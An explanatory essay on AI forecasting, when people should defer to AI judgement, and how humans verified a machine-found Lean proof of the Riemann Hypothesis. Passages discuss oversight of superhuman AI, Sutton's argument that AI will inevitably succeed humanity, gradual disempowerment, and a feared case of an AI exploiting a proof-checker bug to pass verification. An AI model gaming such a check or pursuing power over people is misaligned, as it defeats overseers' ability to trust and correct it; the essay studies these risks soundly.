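In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but might lose their lead by mid-2027. AI caught up with some of the best forecasters sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on its own evolving set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats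 some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with people third and fourth. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, a Slovenian report, says the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

Parity is consistent with the prediction, and one tournament does not establish a meaningful lead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. It says "parity" means that researchers could not statistically distinguish the AI systems from skilled people. Neither result seems to involve a team of trained forecasters with its own tools, the opponent Narayanan and Kapoor had most confidence in.

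Their prediction has held up better than their reasoning. They argued that doing the most computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. But according to Telling the Future, an AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of a forecaster's research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question.

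AI may still be weaker at the forecasts that matter most for exercising power, which are forecasts of what will happen if someone carries out a plan. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts still thought AI was behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

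### How Narayanan and Kapoor have responded

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have responded directly to either result. In *At a glance*, they list their main essays up to August 2026, and no title from that summer mentions forecasting or persuasion.

Narayanan and Kapoor had defended the predictions in 2025 against Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be surprising if people had reached the limit of accuracy. They replied in their AI as Normal Technology guide that they had never meant a biological limit. Better data, training and tools improve human forecasts, and AI can supply all of these. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since each advance in AI also improves the human forecasts it is compared with.

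Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their framework, which concerns AI's effects on society rather than its capabilities. They accept that the whole framework could be wrong, and think this more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In his July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still calls it correct and useful unless such a discontinuity occurs. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is therefore closer to what would change his mind than a win in a forecasting contest is. But he and Kapoor had expected AI to take over more of AI research gradually, so they could accept METR's finding without giving up their framework.

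### Reasoning as a route to power

The main objection to separating reasoning from power is that people have always used reasoning to gain power. Good forecasts make money, for example. The Hindustan Times article describes a Preseen developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even a small advantage in accuracy can be valuable there. In the earlier example, someone who knows an event has a 70% chance of happening can pay 60 cents for a contract worth 70 cents on average, an expected return of about 17%.

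His fortune is limited evidence of skill, because luck could also produce it. If prices are fair, a trader with no special knowledge has at most about a one in 55,000 chance (35/1,940,000) of doing the same, so a million such traders could produce up to about 18 successes. A portfolio run by FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in *Astral Codex Ten*, also reported claims of large stock-market profits but noted that luck could explain them.

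Forecasting can also bring influence over decisions. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, and hedge funds are among the quickest to buy such systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could strengthen rich companies and states, or the developers who decide which positions their models argue for.

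Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that in each case other people decide whether good reasoning leads to power. Other traders have to accept the trade, and an official has to act on the forecast. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay by someone who advises decision-makers, argues that more accurate forecasts alone will not be useful to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note similar barriers to persuasion. An AI has to reach people through platforms that can require verification, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with it.

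This answer works well against the fear that a brilliant system would automatically take control, but less well when institutions want to grant it power because it is brilliant. A bank has little reason to let a mediocre forecaster trade unsupervised, but it may have a strong reason to let an excellent one do so, especially if its competitors already have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of costly errors to discourage companies from giving up too much control, but this deterrent weakens as errors become rarer, even if the remaining ones are worse.

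*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to imagine chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. They would keep the legal authority to overrule it, but if its judgement were usually better than theirs, they would have little reason to do so. The AI would then have gained most of their power because they preferred its judgement to their own.

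## The case for letting better judgement decide

A chief executive who leaves most decisions to an AI gives up power, but if the AI's judgement is better than hers, the company's decisions should improve. Some people think we should defer in the same way to any system that judges better than we do. Overruling it would usually make the outcome worse, and the harm would often fall on other people. If a doctor overrules an AI's correct diagnosis, her patient gets the wrong treatment and doesn't benefit from a person having chosen it.

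Deference means letting another party's judgement settle a decision instead of one's own. In the modest form, people defer case by case. A hospital might let an AI read one kind of scan because the AI has a better record on those scans than the doctors, and take the job back if that record gets worse. In the strong form, people accept AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argues for the strong form. Almost all the evidence concerns the modest form.

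### When to overrule a better judge

Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a doctor answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. In every 100 questions, on average, only the doctor will be wrong on 18 and only the AI on eight. If the doctor always has the last word, she will correct eight of the AI's mistakes but overrule it 18 times when it was right, which adds up to 1,000 more mistakes over 10,000 patients than if the AI decided.

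She could still improve on the AI by overruling it selectively. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and her confidence matches how often she is right, she should overrule the AI whenever she is more than 90% sure. The case for deference therefore depends on whether people know when they are right. This also matters in the off-switch model, a simple game about when a machine should let a person turn it off.

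### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were studying this question long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The experts weighed the evidence in their heads, while the formulas used fixed weights. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in every study, or in all but one by a later count, even though many of them were far from the best possible.

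William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing statistical prediction with expert judgement in 2000 and found that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in only 6% to 16%. Many of the rest were close to ties, but even a tie is a reason to use statistical prediction if it is cheaper.

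Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often.

### Radiologists who could see the AI's answer

Doctors can now see an AI's prediction before they decide, which ought to give them the benefits of both its judgement and their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first issued in 2023) tested this with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some cases from the X-ray alone and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced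 chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A random patient with the condition had an 85% chance of getting a higher risk estimate from it than a random patient without the condition, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

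Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI suspects a problem may be counting the same shadow twice.

The AI did not have the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%. An ideal combination of their readings with the AI's would have scored 0.88, but real radiologists combined the two badly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that a hospital should usually send a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone. The AI in the experiment was an image classifier from 2019, so the results are better evidence of how doctors use advice than of what current systems can do.

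### Pairs against the better partner

The radiologists were not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. On this scale, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows how this second result varied.

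| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

One experiment in their data illustrates the last two rows. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a problem for human oversight of superhuman AI, because the overseer is worse at the task than the AI.

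The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs. An organisation doesn't always know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. The higher score in an experiment is also partly luck, so using it as the benchmark makes the standard slightly too high.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to review the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

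This is the closest thing to a replication with recent models, but it does not separate results by model generation. It also includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so most of the AI systems in it probably predate current ones.

The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this correlation may have other causes. Dividing the work could keep people useful without asking them to overrule a better judge, but they would not be checking the AI's part.

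### What a track record covers

A good record supports deference only on cases like those in the record. Suppose a bank's AI judges 95% of ordinary payments correctly but only 20% of a rare, unfamiliar kind, while the bank's staff get 85% of both kinds right. If a share s of payments is unfamiliar, the AI's accuracy is

0.95(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.95 − 0.75s

The bank should apparently defer to the AI when only 1% of payments are the kind that confuse it, because the AI then gets about 94% right. But fraudsters who discover which payments confuse the AI will send more of them, and once these exceed about 13% of the total, the staff are more accurate. The bank would have had little warning of this from the AI's average record. Accuracy can also fall without an adversary when the setting changes, as happened when Epic's sepsis tool went from internal tests into hospitals.

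Deference can also make an AI's track record harder to check. Doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill, so if an AI wrongly clears someone, the hospital may never find out. And once the AI decides every case, there are no human decisions to compare with its own. A hospital could reduce both problems by having doctors read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answers, then investigating any disagreements.

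### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even a perfect record would not settle who should decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that people who know best are therefore entitled to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he had used the same argument against giving economists extra votes.

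A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund thinks any justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, where "qualified" rules out views such as the belief that one's own race should rule others. Expertise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine.

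Estlund thinks accuracy matters, because if fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin tosses. He compares democracy with a jury trial. A jailer should not release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury was wrong, since the verdict came from a proper procedure that tends to get things right. Estlund accepts that some procedures may be more accurate than democracy, but he denies that accuracy alone would give them authority.

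Estlund's argument has little force against the modest form of deference, because a patient can consent to an AI's diagnosis and an elected parliament can pass a law assigning tax fraud detection to an AI. It does show that better judgement is not enough to justify letting an AI govern. But if AI is kept from governing for this reason, people may have to live with worse decisions than they could have had, and a supporter of deference can fairly ask how many avoidable deaths would be too many.

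Viehoff (2016) notes in *Authority and Expertise* that critics see no principled way to decide which points of view are qualified, and offers an argument that avoids this problem. We have reason to do what morality requires, and following a more reliable judge can help us do it. But this works only if we can identify who is more reliable, because someone who is as bad at choosing experts as at solving the original problem gains nothing by obeying an expert. Viehoff thinks citizens in a diverse society usually cannot identify political experts well enough for any expert to have general authority over them, though they may still consider expertise when they vote.

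Viehoff writes about human experts, but the same condition applies to AI. A hospital can meet it for X-rays by measuring the AI's accuracy, but a government that asks an AI whether to go to war has no comparable record to consult.

### Deferring on facts and on values

Supporters of human control often suggest that AI should tell us the facts while people decide what to value. The model that Agarwal and colleagues use for a radiologist's decision shows how this could work. If p is the probability that a patient has a disease, the radiologist should recommend a follow-up when

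p / (1 − p) > cost of a needless follow-up / cost of a missed disease

An AI may estimate p, the probability of disease, better than any doctor, but the threshold for recommending a follow-up depends on how bad people think each mistake is. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up, the radiologist should recommend one whenever p is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two patients with a 20% risk could therefore make different choices without disagreeing about any medical fact.

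An AI that recommends a follow-up without giving a probability has already weighed the harm of an unnecessary follow-up against the harm of missing a needed one, and its users may not know how. People who want to defer to AI only on facts should therefore ask it for probabilities.

Reserving questions of value for people is harder to justify if AI also reasons better about ethics. Such an AI might notice contradictions in our principles or people whose interests we had ignored. A society that practised slavery would have done far less harm if it had deferred to a better moral judge. Estlund also accepts that there are moral truths and that some people know them better than others, so he cannot treat values as a matter of taste.

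But showing that an AI is better than people at ethics would be much harder than showing that it is better at reading X-rays. We can compare a moral judgement only with other moral judgements, whereas we can check a forecast against what happens. If we score the AI by how often it agrees with us, no score can show that it is better than we are. Finding its arguments convincing is not enough either, because participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments could hardly tell when their partner said something false.

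We could test whether the AI's principles are consistent and whether people still accept its arguments after hearing the best replies. These tests would catch some bad reasoning, but consistent principles can still be wrong. A slave-owning society would probably have rejected a better moral judge as unreliable, so Viehoff's condition is hardest to meet where deference would do the most good.

The right choice sometimes depends partly on the person choosing. An AI might correctly predict that a woman would earn less and worry more as a musician, but whether she should become one still depends on what she wants from life. Questions of justice are different, because wanting an unjust law does not make it just. On those questions, the case for letting people decide depends less on the distinction between facts and values than on Estlund's point about authority and the difficulty of recognising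 a better moral judge.

### Accepting a successor

Sutton set out his case for succession in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

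He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity.

This argument predicts who will hold power, but it doesn't show that they would use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor reject its fourth step because they think people can limit the power of a very capable system. Miotti proposes a treaty to prevent the third, though Sutton's first step is a reason to doubt that the treaty would work.

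Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People, animals and plants reproduce without understanding how their own intelligence works, but designers can understand and change what they build. He regards the arrival of designed intelligence as one of the universe's four great stages, along with dust, stars and life. He suggests we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and take pride in them. He also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", and that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons.

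Patel accepted the four steps but objected that kinship is not enough, since we would not want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis even though they would be human. He thought developers should try to give AI good values first, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, but said that change should be voluntary. That condition conflicts with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide.

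In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development and argued for decentralised cooperation instead of central control based on fear. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades to develop and thinks the outcome will be an "unalloyed good".

The evidence from radiology and hotel reviews does very little to support this strong form of deference. A hospital that defers to an AI on X-rays can stop if the results get worse, but people who handed power to a successor might be unable to take it back.

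### A loss of influence that nobody chose

People could also lose control without deciding to accept a successor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen through many separate decisions to replace people with AI, even if AI improves gradually and no AI system tries to seize power.

They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on people. Pay for human work accounts for about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere, and states need taxpayers. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of this leverage. A state that raised most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

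Each step in handing decisions to AI could be sensible. A company might let an AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses better and faster than its managers. Competitors that kept people in charge would lose business until they also switched to AI. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence public opinion and the law, which would make it easier to replace more people.

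Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people remain well off but have less and less say over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for resources such as land and energy.

A supporter of deference might accept people losing influence relative to AI, since it may not matter much who makes decisions if the decisions are better and people are richer. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the system produced good results for people because it depended on them, and might stop once it no longer needed them. Someone living on a generous state income, for example, would have no way to make the state keep paying.

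Checking an AI's record case by case would not prevent this. The company can measure whether the AI chooses good suppliers, but that record doesn't show what happens to workers' influence when every company makes the same choice. Consent to each step has the same limitation, because people may not have agreed to the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep much of their leverage. Governments could also tax AI companies and give every citizen a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies' political influence to weaken such efforts, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. But a gradual process would leave time for elections, and voters could act while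 governments still depended on them.

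## Whether people can check work they could not have done

Voters, doctors, officials and managers who want to keep some influence over decisions that AI makes must be able to tell good decisions from bad ones. For some kinds of work, people can check an answer they could never have found. If judging work always required the ability to produce it, they would have little chance of keeping that influence.

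### Why checking can be easier than producing

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a child who could not solve it can check a completed grid in a few minutes. The child only has to confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. If the number has 600 digits, finding the factors may be beyond any existing machine, but a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second.

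For some problems, a short test can show whether an answer is correct, however much more capable the solver is than the checker. For example, a child could check a superintelligence's sudoku solution as easily as a classmate's.

Many tasks have no such test. To confirm that a chess move is the best available, an overseer would have to work through the opponent's replies, her own answers to those replies, and so on, which is the same work as finding the move. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. That answer would confirm that checking is sometimes much easier than producing a solution, but it would not help with tasks that have no easy check.

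Some tests can show that a problem exists but not that there are none. If an AI claims to have found a security flaw in a program, engineers can try to use the flaw to break into a test copy. If the AI claims that the program has no flaws, they have no comparable test. Most assurances of safety are claims that nothing will go wrong, so they are usually harder to check than warnings.

### Four kinds of task

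Whether people can check superhuman work depends on what could show that the work is right.

| Kind of task | Example | What settles whether the work is right |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check available | a proof written in Lean | a program that tests every step |
| Quick and cheap outcome | a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand | waiting a day |
| Slow or irreversible outcome | a plan for storing nuclear waste | events decades later, perhaps too late to correct |
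| Question of value | how severely to punish burglary | no outcome |

A formal check lets people accept a single result from a system they do not trust. Outcomes that arrive quickly rarely justify that much confidence in one answer, but people can use them to build up the system's track record over many cases, as a hospital can with X-rays.

An AI's track record comes too late when its advice takes years to prove right or wrong. Suppose a government makes ten decisions a year on an AI's advice, and each takes 15 years to show whether it was right. The government will have made 150 decisions before it can judge the first year's advice. Where a single failure would be irreversible, even a long record of success may not be enough to justify relying on the AI. On questions of value, people can only compare the AI's judgement with other judgements.

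Most jobs have some parts that are easier to check than others. Engineers can check the structural calculations for a new hospital, but nobody will know for decades whether the town needed it, and nobody can calculate whether the money should have gone to a school instead. An official who sees that the calculations are correct may become too confident in the rest of the plan.

A task can also become easier to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, a Spanish account of Lean, says that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and ended up "99% sure" of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check it. This effort lasted until 2014 and took about 20 years of human labour, by his estimate in The Indian Express. In September 2026 Anthropic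 said that Claude had translated an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Work of this kind could make it practical to formally check many more results.

### A proof that nobody had read

The hardest test of this approach so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the infinite sum

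ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a smooth formula, so the hypothesis implies that the primes are spread as evenly as possible.

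Alpöge published his proof as computer code for Lean, which also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Alpöge added a four-page statement but no proof that a mathematician could read in the usual way. Even he, who directed the work, could not vouch for the whole argument from his own understanding. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had taken his account of them from a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense".

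The next day, the people who develop Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof met four criteria. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published them nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Put as questions, they are:

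1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the original problem?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean processes all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

### What people still had to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of a file, but people have to decide whether that statement is the one they care about. Buzzard shows how easily they can get this wrong with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement.

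The Riemann Hypothesis was an unusually good case because people could know what the proof was meant to establish without reading its 17 million lines. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. It fits on one line, according to Xataka, and Alpöge did not write it. It depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which people had also checked for reasons unrelated to his proof.

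Other statements are much longer. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in its statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of new code.

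People will have serious difficulty checking an AI's work on new mathematics if the AI invents its own concepts. They will have to understand its definitions before they know what it has proved. They can skip the proof, but the definitions alone may take months to read.

### What the machines checked

Compiling the code required powerful computers but no mathematical judgement. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he saw it compile. The company then gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An overseer who has to borrow equipment from the company under review is not fully independent. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled and that they had produced the same exported file.

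The checkers also had to make sure that the proof established the right statement. A library of that size could contain, by accident or design, its own version of the zeta function under a familiar name. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann Hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem, and they matched.

A proof can also go wrong by assuming what it should prove. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, searched the code for unproved assumptions and found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported the same result in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help run their checks. People don't have to trust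 Claude for the results, because Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat his checks, and Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof.

The remaining danger was a flaw in Lean itself. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. A bug in the kernel could let it accept a false proof. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to.

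One defence is to have several kernels check the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Suppose each of three kernels has a 1% chance of having a bug that makes it wrongly accept this proof. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three wrongly accept it is one in a million. But if the logical rules that all three follow also have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw that lets the proof through, the total risk is about one in 1,000, and adding more kernels will hardly reduce it.

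Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, deal with that shared risk. Con-leche comes with a proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The proof needs some assumption like this because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which guards against bugs in the software that turns Lean code into a working program.

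Claude wrote con-leche and its proof of consistency under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. An AI from the same family therefore wrote both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. But an error in con-leche could mislead people here only if it happened to fit Alpöge's proof, the official kernel had missed it, and older, independently written kernels also accepted the false proof. One of these, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. All the kernels worked on an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original files.

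Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", according to Xataka. That seems reasonable, and few human proofs of similar length have been checked as thoroughly. People became this confident in about a day, without matching Claude's mathematical ability.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Only one of the original files contained comments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese report. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting everything the final theorems did not use. They could remove at most about 8%, and their shortened version never compiled. They also found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including a lot of established mathematics not yet in Mathlib.

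On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, which Claude had written under their direction. They have about 300,000 lines, including explanations for readers, and about 76,000 lines. Sernau said that he had replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long argument, simplified it, and then grouped the result into definitions again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments.

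People could trust the new versions as soon as the machines had checked them, because a mistake in the simplification would have made the proof fail. Rubinstein announced the next day that the compact version had passed all his checks, including six different kernels. ITHome reports that an ordinary computer with 12 cores can build it in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. So many more people can repeat the check themselves.

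The shorter version is also closer to something a person could read. At 30 seconds a line, 17 million lines would take about 70 working years to read, while 76,000 would take around four working months. But someone who spent those months confirming each line might still not understand the idea behind the proof. Sernau's team stressed that only machines had verified the new version and that no mathematician had read all of it.

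### Being sure without understanding

Mathematicians normally become sure of a proof by understanding it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Head Topics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, so he will very probably accept a proof that passes. He did not yet understand the claimed proof and said he would still "have to do the work".

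Rubinstein has begun that work with Claude and two other AI tools. His working draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and deals only with the original Riemann Hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from two estimates that it proves and an upper limit on a sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that upper limit to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The draft therefore does not prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and the complete argument exists only in Lean.

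In public discussion, people have often confused the proof's length with how hard it is to understand. Alpöge originally said that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said he had been joking, and admitted that the code contained a lot that was unnecessary. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure in December.

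The Fields Medallist Terence Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He compared the work to strip-mining. The article also cites William Thurston's 1994 view that mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly. But Buzzard told Live Science, before the Riemann proof appeared, that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. Mathematics has coped with such papers, although somebody understood each part.

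How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the result. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the general form of the Riemann Hypothesis, and they can now use those theorems without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Understanding the proof matters more when they want to know what else its method could do. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many ideas people had already tried. Alpöge and Claude's proof seemed very different to him at first glance.

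An overseer can also know that a result is correct without knowing whether it is safe to publish. According to Live Science, a solution to the P versus NP problem could threaten most current encryption. Lean could confirm that such a solution is correct, but its check would not show how criminals might use it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, had not decided by early December whether to pay. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that any award will have to wait until formal verification is complete, and quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute must also decide how much credit Alpöge deserves, which Lean cannot determine. Bridson praised the announcement but expected the path to real understanding to be "long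 and difficult".

### OpenAI's manuscripts

Most of the mathematics that AI produced in the autumn of 2026 did not come with such a complete check. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three, none of which had a Lean proof, leaving 719, which is why reports give both numbers. It withdrew them because a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

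OpenAI says that 300 of the 719 main results have formal proofs in Lean. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code, but found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. By his figures, about 250 papers, just over a third, had code that stated their main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but anyone who read only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

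Buzzard added that nobody had yet systematically applied his tests to many of the other papers, although he had no particular reason to expect failures. We cannot infer the error rate from three withdrawals, because people had carefully checked only some of the manuscripts.

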